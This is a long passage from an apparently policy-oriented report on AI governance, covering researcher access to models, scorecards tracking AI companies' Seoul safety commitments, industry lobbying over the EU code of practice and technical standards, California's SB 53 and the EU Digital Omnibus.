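A similar rule for AI would let the doctoral student ask a regulator for anonymised logs of medical questions, and the company could not refuse just because it disliked her last paper. The rule would also cover companies that invite no testers, which voluntary schemes cannot do.

The European experience also suggests that legally required access could come too slowly for AI. The Union adopted the Act in 2022, but the detailed rules for access to non-public data took effect only in October 2025, and an AI model can become obsolete in far less time than that. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. By contrast, METR's staff started work inside Anthropic within weeks of the company's promise of stronger outside assessment,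 and they probably saw more than a cautious regulator would have ordered a company to show.

Even if the law required companies to give testers access, testers would still depend on governments. A British law could require Anthropic to submit a model to UK AISI before selling it in Britain, but it could not override an American export ban. Testers who needed a regulator's approval would be vulnerable to its politics, and ministers in London and Washington have already shown how quickly they can change an institute's mandate. Someone must also be able to interpret what the company hands over. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as EconoTimes reported.

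A law is therefore better justified as a minimum standard. It could guarantee a public body time with each frontier model before release and give academics a way to get access without going through the company, while leaving companies free to offer METR more. It could also give every tester the right that METR negotiated, to tell readers when a company has removed evidence and whether the conclusions depend on it. This would place little burden on companies and would not require them to reveal trade secrets.

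## Checking whether companies keep their promises

Researchers and campaigners can use public documents to grade AI companies on their promises, so they don't need special access. Their grading since 2023 has led companies to disclose more, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that it changes how companies build or release their models.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the promises. Each company undertook to:

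1. assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release, and consider the results of outside tests where appropriate
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and monitor how close its models come to them
3. explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or release the model at all
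5. keep investing in its ability to do these things
6. assign staff, responsibilities and enough resources to them
7. publish how it is carrying out the promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit
8. explain what part outsiders play in assessing its risks, its framework and whether it follows that framework

The companies also endorsed a list of existing good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and protecting unreleased weights from theft. This list closely follows the promises some of them made to the White House in 2023.

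The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They set themselves one deadline, agreeing that by the Paris summit in February 2025 each would publish a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks.

The fourth promise could require a company to abandon a model it had spent years developing. But the companies choose their own thresholds, and they may change their approach if they publicly explain why. Under the eighth promise, companies must say how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company could keep it by writing that no outsiders are involved.

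### Why outsiders keep score

The British and South Korean hosts appointed nobody to check the promises, although there was already reason to doubt that companies would keep them without prompting. At Bletchley, four developers had agreed to let the British institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not provided this access by late April 2024. The British technology ministry told the magazine that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary promises were enough.

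The summit hosts probably had little wish to grade companies they had just persuaded to sign, and few other people were checking. On the day of the announcement, Stein-Perlman (2024) complained in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* that people paid almost no attention to what the existing safety documents said or whether companies followed them. He ran two tracking projects himself, but neither has been updated since September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Outsiders can start this work without waiting for a government, but nobody is obliged to continue it if they stop.

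### How to make a scorecard

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks eight promises made by sixteen companies into 30 yes-or-no items. For example, a promise about research on social risks became four items: whether the company empowers its trust and safety staff, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

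The researchers then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item, and agreed on 363 (about 76 per cent). The whole team discussed the other 117. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague, so more careful scoring could not have eliminated it.

Some scorers also let companies reply before publication. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project sent companies its draft scores in 2023 so that they could contest them. In later editions, the team asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Involving companies catches mistakes, but it favours those with enough staff to fill in long forms.

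Suppose the patients' charity wants to score two companies that have promised to "handle reports of dangerous medical advice responsibly". It breaks the promise into four items and looks for evidence.

| Item | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a public form for reports | Yes | Yes |
| Has a doctor read every report | Yes | No information |
| Replies within fifteen days | Yes | No information |
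| Corrects the fault | No | Yes |

If each item is worth one point and items with no information earn nothing, Company A scores 75 per cent and Company B scores 50 per cent. If the charity leaves out the items for which it has no information, Company B scores two out of two, or 100 per cent, and ranks first. Company B also ranks first if those items count as zero but correcting the fault is worth three points, because it then has four of the six available points, or 67 per cent, against 50 per cent for Company A.

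The charity could defend any of these methods. Giving no points when a company discloses nothing encourages companies to publish, but it gives a company that does good work without disclosing it the same score as one that does no work. A careful scorer would therefore publish the ranking under several methods. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which scores countries, includes an analysis of how missing data and modelling choices affect its results.

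### What the scorers found

Just before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published 42 points of good practice for frontier AI companies. A team including the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh quickly reviewed the six biggest companies against them. He wrote in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start* that none met every standard. For instance, no company had prepared responses to worst-case scenarios or let outsiders scrutinise its training data.

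The sixteen companies in the White House study scored 53 per cent on average, ranging from 83 per cent for OpenAI to 13 per cent for Apple. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good security and sensible reasons not to describe it. The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-made sound and images, is also misleading, because companies that made no such models received the points anyway. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

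The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker found that only six of the sixteen Seoul companies had fully complied. Four more had partly complied and six had fallen short, ITU reported. Meta, Mistral and xAI were among those that had not kept every part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early list, records published frameworks without grading them. It includes ten of the original sixteen signatories, among them Meta and xAI, whose framework was a draft. The Midas Project did not think either company had published what it promised. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

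The institute's index covers much more than the Seoul promises. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew. The experts decided how much weight to give each heading. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

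Small differences in these grades mean very little. OpenAI averaged 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the report gives it a C+ in one place and a C in another. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, although Alibaba's letter grade was as good or better in all six areas. But rounding can't explain the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33.

The most important finding concerns the fourth Seoul promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced some binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. The companies argue that a pause by one careful developer would achieve little if its rivals carried on. That may be true, but the Seoul text makes no exception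 for competition. It does let companies change their approach and explain why, so they can argue that they have not broken their promise.

### Whether exposure changes conduct

The transparency index offers the best evidence that scoring can change what companies do. In 2023 its team scored ten companies on 100 items, such as whether they disclosed their training data, and the average score was 37. For the 2024 edition the team asked companies for reports, and fourteen sent them. The average rose to 58. Companies published new information on about 17 items each, and every company that appeared in both editions disclosed something new.

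Wan and colleagues are describing the effects of their own project, but anyone can read the reports and see what was new. Much of the rise in disclosure came from asking companies directly, so the request may have mattered more than the embarrassment of a low score. The change was also only in disclosure, and a company can publish how much energy it used to train a model without using less for the next one.

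By 2025 the average had fallen back to 41. The team had made the test harder, with 55 new items out of 100 and only nine unchanged, and the group of companies was different, so the fall does not show that companies had lost nearly all the openness they had gained. Some did become more secretive, however. AI21 Labs, which was still among the top three, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

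Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, claims a similar effect for the safety index. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), he says that its survey is already influencing discussions inside companies and that more than half of them now take part. Five of the nine answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not. Companies that answer may care what the institute thinks of them, but four of the five respondents weakened their pledges to pause during the same period.

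In February 2025 an unauthorised change to the hidden instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused it to censor political content. In May another unauthorised change led it to make racially charged statements. Newspapers and technology sites covered both incidents, and xAI responded to the embarrassment by publishing the instructions on a website for sharing code and promising to keep them up to date. A year later the instructions were still public, and the Future of Life Institute found the same at only one of the other companies, Anthropic. However, the latest update it found to Grok's instructions was from December 2025, six months earlier.

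Journalists could point to particular answers that Grok had given, and xAI could easily respond by publishing Grok's instructions. A low grade for risk management usually comes with neither specific examples nor an easy response. Publishing the instructions also let outsiders spot a later change, but it did not prevent one.

Companies may take a promise more seriously when somebody can enforce it. In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general over its conversion to a more conventional company. One term gave the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not the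 intent behind it, since only two of the foundation's eleven directors are now separate from the company. The appointment came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices, so the deadline may not have been the only reason for it.

Scorecards can also work indirectly, by giving other people information to use. Kogen, cited by Wang and colleagues, interviewed companies and campaign groups about an older ranking of technology companies by their respect for users' rights, and found that it gave social movements clear, newsworthy information. The team behind the transparency index says that its first edition contributed to the EU's transparency rules for AI models. If so, the index helped change the text of a law, which could matter more than companies gaining a few points for disclosure.

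### Objections to scorecards

Scorers mostly read documents, so companies can improve their grades by writing better documents. In the White House study, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's safety frameworks as "substantially implemented", but it based the Anthropic judgement on the company's own survey answer, and it says it cannot verify such claims.

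Scorers can reduce this problem by grading conduct as well. The institute's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a critic from speaking, although its written policy on whistleblowers was reasonable. They also considered lawsuits, safety incidents and test results. But scorers learn about misconduct only when it becomes public.

The scorers' own opinions can also influence the grades. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI, and Axios noted that several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns. Two of the 37 headings are whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably decline to do either and still develop AI carefully. Mistral objects that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights and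 let customers add their own safety controls.

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, but it publishes its evidence, so readers can give less weight to the categories they disagree with. They can also compare its results with those of scorers who have different priorities. The transparency index mainly measures what companies disclose, and a company's score does not depend on whether it worries about superintelligence. That index also placed Mistral and xAI in its bottom group. Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, and its release of open weights does not explain why.

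It is harder to answer the objection that publicity works only on companies that care about their reputation. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not reply to the 2026 survey, and they are unlikely to lose many customers over a bad grade from an American charity. Even companies that do care may do just enough to avoid embarrassment. The 2025 transparency index included five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all five finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top. The three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95 points, sell mainly to other businesses. Corporate customers can ask for information before signing a contract, so they may have more influence than public criticism.

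### Promises that have become legal duties

Laws can bind companies that ignore their grades, and some now cover parts of the Seoul promises. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which was the main commitment due by the Paris summit. California and New York also require developers to report the most serious incidents, within 15 days and 72 hours respectively, and within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These reporting rules matter because OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with binding law, and Meta declined to sign it.

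As these deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks. Over the same period, the first four weakened their pledges to pause, and the reporting rules do not cover those pledges. The state laws also define incidents narrowly, for example as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The charity's forty reports of dangerous doses would probably not count as incidents.

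## Shaping laws, codes and technical standards

Whether the charity's forty reports count as incidents depends on how "incident" is defined. Legislators in California and New York settled their definitions while the bills could still be changed. Outsiders who want a different definition need to know who is writing it and when it can still be changed. They usually have six chances to influence the wording of a rule.

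| Stage | What outsiders can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Persuade a minister or legislator that a problem needs a rule | Evidence, press coverage or a friend in office |
| Draft | Offer wording, or join the group that writes it | An early invitation and a lawyer |
| Consultation | Comment on a published draft | A few days' work |
| Amendment | Find a legislator to propose a change and others to vote for it | Staff who can meet dozens of politicians over several months |
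| Technical standard | Help to write the methods by which companies show that they comply | An expert who can attend meetings for years |
| Enforcement | Complain to a regulator, an ombudsman or a court | Records of harm, and patience |

The charity has the resources to respond to a consultation. Securing an amendment would be harder, because a member of parliament would have to propose replacing "death or serious injury" with "advice that put a patient in hospital" and then find the votes. *David and Goliath* (2019), a study of lobbying over EU privacy law, describes the amendment phase as typically the core of lobbying and long enough for many interests to make their case. Far fewer people follow the technical standards that come after the vote, although these can determine what a law requires in practice.

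### Who can afford to be present

In 2025, the technology industry declared €151 million in lobbying spending in Brussels, up from €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Pisonero Hernández's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* counted only large technology companies and reported €73 million in 2026, including €10 million from Meta, €9 million from Amazon and €8 million from Apple. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) reported that Amazon's budget had grown by €2 million in a year.

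Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, compiled these totals from companies' declared figures and consider them too low. The totals cover lobbying on every subject, but AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to the groups' research in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). In 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, 66 per cent of European Parliament members' meetings on AI were with corporate interests, up from 56 per cent between 2019 and 2022, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

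Meta disclosed about $26 million in US federal lobbying for 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed roughly $3 million each. These figures exclude election spending. US and European disclosure rules also differ, so comparing these figures with European ones does not show whether Meta gives Congress a higher priority than Brussels.

Money helps mainly by paying for staff. A large company can send one person to a consultation, another to a standards meeting and a third to a minister's office in the same week. Civil society groups often had only one or two people to follow the entire ten-month drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

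### The European code of practice

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets broad duties for companies that build general-purpose models. All of them must document their models and have a copyright policy. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could spread widely through society. The voluntary code explains how to meet these duties.

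Thirteen independent experts, most of them academics and including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission. They started in September 2024 and heard from about 1,000 participants in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). They released drafts in November, December and March, and took written comments after each one. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, two months late, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

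Influence is unusually easy to trace here because the successive drafts are public and some of the lobbying papers leaked. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl, follows one phrase through the drafts. The second draft listed systemic risks that developers must check for, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination", and had a separate, optional list of risks to consider. Google and Microsoft each argued, in identical wording, that discrimination of this kind belonged on the optional list, and the third draft moved it there.

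The third draft softened the copyright rules too. It replaced a duty to carry out due diligence on datasets bought or taken from others with a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". It also contained no performance indicators, the measurable targets that outsiders might have used to judge a company. The experts said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

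The sequence of events fits what the companies said they wanted, but the drafters gave their own reason. They argued that a developer cannot know every way customers will use a general-purpose model, so the businesses that build applications on it should be responsible for human rights violations. The argument is reasonable regardless of who made it first, but it is weaker when a model gives worse answers about one ethnic group in every application, because only the developer can retrain the model.

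Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to the Commission, alarmed that checking for risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. They and the rights groups then won back some protection. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code* describes the final text as an attempted compromise. The list of risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess still omits risks to fundamental rights, but each of these developers must also list other risks that could be systemic. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights and copyright, and that developers had obtained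 important concessions. The effect on rights now depends largely on how strictly the Commission's AI Office reviews the companies' own lists.

### The complaint about privileged access

The AI Office invited model developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the promised minutes. These organisations took part in crowded online plenaries, where they submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meeting. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

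In January 2025, Google had made the opposite complaint to the Commission, that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but most participants were watching a video call, whereas the developers were talking to the people who controlled the draft.

The arrangement can be defended. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed out that the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all, and he thought the process could be seen as a compromise. The developers would also have to carry out whatever the experts wrote, so they could give useful advice on what was workable that other groups could not. Because signing was voluntary, a code that the main developers rejected would have achieved very little, which gave them a strong bargaining position with or without workshops. Euronews reported that the Commission denied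 favouring anyone.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access when the text was nearly finished. This late access is harder to defend, because the deadline for everyone else's comments had passed and nobody else could respond to what those companies said.

The campaigners also objected to the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, and another belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners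 that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The consultants mostly organised meetings, but insiders said they also summarised written comments for the drafters, and inconvenient points can easily be left out of a summary.

Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Other groups stayed because they feared that the minimum standard would fall even lower without them, though one representative worried that staying let the Commission claim they approved. Most leading Western developers eventually signed, but Meta did not.

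Outsiders could still apply pressure at the enforcement stage. A member of the European Parliament complained to the Ombudsman that the code seemed to allow exemptions from the Act's requirement that developers keep energy data on their models. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the end of the resulting inquiry in October 2026. The Ombudsman can only encourage the Commission to act, so the complaint has put pressure on the Commission but created no new duty for companies.

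### California's second attempt

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. Campaign groups including Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

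Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since small models used in risky settings could also do harm. He then asked three academics to help California find a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

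Critics had reason to be wary, because Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had fought the bill, had invested in her start-up. Yet the group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in draft in March 2025 and in final form in June, recommended much of what the bill's supporters wanted. It took no position on any particular bill. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was already sponsoring a smaller bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

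| The report's recommendation | What SB 53 provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety and security practices, testing, training data and the effects of their models | Large developers publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer publishes a report with each new model | Adopted for safety, not for training data |
| The state should collect reports of harmful incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the public can report them too | Adopted, with a narrow definition |
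| Insiders who report dangers should have protection | Protection for some employees | Largely adopted |
| Outsiders should assess models, and researchers should have a safe harbour | Developers say how far they used outside evaluators | Mostly absent |
| Thresholds should combine several measures and change with the technology | Duties depend on computing power and, for the heaviest ones, revenue above $500 million, with a yearly review | Largely adopted |

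The timing strongly suggests that the report influenced the text of SB 53. The February version protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster but had no rules on safety frameworks or incidents. Wiener added those rules in July, three weeks after the final report, and cited the report. When Newsom signed the law, he also presented it as following the experts' advice.

Wiener had already included safety plans in the bill that Newsom vetoed, so the report's main contribution was probably political. Newsom could justify signing a bill that resembled part of the one he had rejected by saying that experts he chose had recommended it, and a senator could tell doubtful colleagues the same thing. Academics who want to influence legislation may do more by making an existing idea politically acceptable than by proposing a new one.

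The campaigners made concessions to achieve this success. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, nor does it ban the release of a dangerous one. A July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but this requirement was removed before the final vote. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company that spends billions on computing could absorb. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, much of which companies had already promised in Seoul.

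Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that signed the European code as already compliant. That approach could have spared companies duplicate paperwork, but it would also have let officials in Brussels decide how much protection Californians get.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

A federal law could undo state laws like this one. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have let evaluators work without a licence, allowed the government to block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and overridden some state laws. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to The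 Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The critics had no formal process to take part in, but they changed Anthropic's plans within days by publicly analysing its draft in detail. They could do this only because somebody leaked the draft. It probably also helped that Anthropic's reputation rests partly on its concern for safety. The same criticism might not have moved a company that had never claimed to want strict rules. So far the critics have obtained a promise to change one part of the draft. The threshold of imminent catastrophe is a separate issue, and it matters more for dangers that are hard to prove in advance.

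### How a technical standard becomes law

The AI Act requires companies to use suitable data for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides on welfare claims, and to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. It does not specify how many errors are acceptable. The EU leaves such details to standards, as it does for toys and medical devices.

In February 2026, the European Commission explained to the Ombudsman how standards supporting the AI Act are made. The Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it and opens the draft to public comment, and the national standards bodies then vote. The Commission checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the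 matching parts of the Act. A company can comply in another way, but it would have to prove that it does, so most will follow the standard.

A patients' group, for instance, would want to know whether the standard requires a test on elderly patients or only a written procedure for choosing tests. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory for *Bias baked in* (2025) that standards tend to focus on process, which can make outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, warned that a company could complete every required check for bias in its data and still sell a system that discriminates.

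*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, concluded that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. However, the Commission can refuse a bad standard. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside companies, as a way of meeting the Act's rules on quality management, because the two understand "risk" differently. The Act is concerned with harm to people, while ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives.

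### Why few civil society groups sit on the committees

Most participants join through a national standards body, which usually charges a fee. A multinational can join in each country where it has a branch and so put several employees on the committee. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Consultants do not have to say publicly who pays them. The rules also limit what members can reveal about one another, which makes it hard for a newcomer to find allies.

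The work takes years and requires people who understand both machine learning and discrimination law. Such people are scarce, and companies pay them well. The EU funds some participation. On average it gives the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million a year, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000 for their work on standards of every kind, not only AI. The total is about €2.6 million a year, about a quarter of what Meta declares for lobbying in Brussels.

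The Observatory and the Commission disagree about how badly they are outnumbered. CEN and CENELEC publish no membership list, so the Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they worked on JTC 21. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies employed 24, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9 per cent, came from civil society. In response, the Commission cited a questionnaire from within the committee, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

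These findings may be closer than they look. If we add the 29 people outside the Observatory's four groups to the academics and civil society, the share from outside companies and consultancies is 45 per cent. The two counts could nearly agree if some consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. Neither count covers every member, and both may be skewed. People who promote their work on LinkedIn may be more likely than other members to work for companies or consultancies, and people who answer a survey on inclusiveness may care more about it. A published list of members and their employers would settle the question.

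A member who chairs a group and writes the first draft can have more influence than four who comment on it. The ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and an association of small businesses runs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management. But large companies have an advantage in drafting too, since they can offer their internal policies as a starting point.

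The Observatory took its complaint about secrecy to the Ombudsman in July 2025, asking that the Commission publish members' affiliations and the minutes. The Commission replied that it held no list of affiliations and that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. Its strongest argument was that if JTC 21 followed the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, the companies that build AI systems could not take part.

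The decision came sixteen months later, in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The campaigners received extensive explanations, including the Commission's seventeen-page reply, but no right to see the minutes.

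### The Digital Omnibus

The standards were also late, which gave the Commission its main reason to delay the law. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules. It argued that companies could not reasonably comply with high-risk duties without finished standards explaining how. More than forty chief executives of European companies had already asked for a two-year pause.

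Over 120 civil society organisations and trade unions asked the Commission to leave the existing protections alone, but they did not prevent a delay. The part of the Omnibus that amends the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. It postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had first suggested starting earlier if the standards were ready, with these dates as the latest possible, but the final law made them the fixed start dates. Companies gained certainty, but a job applicant whom a biased system rejects before the new dates cannot rely on the postponed duties.

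Campaigners did get the ban they wanted on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission's proposal had not included one. In the following weeks, users of xAI's Grok produced large numbers of such images of women and some of children. Groups working on violence against women and on child protection demanded a ban, many politicians joined them, and the Parliament and member states added one to the Omnibus. It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban carries penalties and is the kind of red line on AI use that the coalitions at the UN dialogue could not get into a summary.

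The two outcomes differed for reasons that had little to do with how many letters people wrote. Supporters of the ban could point to identifiable victims and a front-page scandal, and hardly any respectable company wanted to defend the product. Keeping the original dates would have immediately cost thousands of businesses money, to prevent harms that mostly affect people one at a time, through rejected applications. Campaigners also found it easier to add a popular clause to a bill that governments wanted to pass than to stop the bill.

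Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Omnibus, article by article, with technology companies' lobbying and concluded that the companies had shaped it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026). A match in wording or aims is worth knowing about, but several governments also wanted the delay, and the missing standards were a real problem. It would be more troubling if companies had deliberately slowed the work in JTC 21 and then cited the delay. The committee's secrecy makes that hard to rule out, but there is no public evidence of it, and turning fundamental rights into tests is difficult enough to explain a missed deadline.

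### Is this regulatory capture?

Companies can get some of what they want without capturing a rule, so anyone alleging capture needs some view of what the public interest required. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. These are impressions, but they suggest that studies of amendments could miss the most important stage, when companies help decide which problems deserve a law.

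Few studies measure whose preferences made it into the final AI Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) compared different groups' initial preferences, using responses to the EU's public consultations. Almost all supported some form of regulation, but businesses worried less about the technology's dangers and preferred looser rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. To learn whose preferences survived, researchers would have to score each provision of the final Act against those responses. The published evidence on that question is mostly case studies by campaigners, who understandably choose the cases that worry them.

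These cases give mixed evidence of industry capture. The shift on discrimination in the code's third draft looks most like capture, because companies privately asked for a specific change and got it, while people who might suffer from biased models had no comparable access. California's report is evidence against capture, because a group with ties to opponents of regulation still recommended a good deal of regulation. The nudification ban also shows that spending does not decide every outcome.

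Personal interests can matter as well as corporate ones. In 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who sat on the boards of C3.ai and Google Cloud, as its envoy for industrial AI. It said he would suspend those roles until his term ended in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). Four civil society organisations complained, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. Suspending board roles does not affect shareholdings, and a campaigner objected in Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* that Snabe also owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies.

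There is still a good case for industry helping to write the rules. Its engineers know which tests are reliable, how long an evaluation takes and which safeguards fail when millions of people use a product. Without their advice, a rule could require steps that are impossible, or easy but useless. Companies also have to apply the standards, and smaller companies need standards clear enough to follow without a legal department.

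That argument justifies hearing from companies, but not hearing from them in private or letting one company speak through several national delegations. An engineer's advice on testing is just as useful when the minutes are public, and rights groups can then point out where it is wrong. Officials could keep genuine trade secrets out of the published record, as European regulators already do when they order platforms to share data with researchers.

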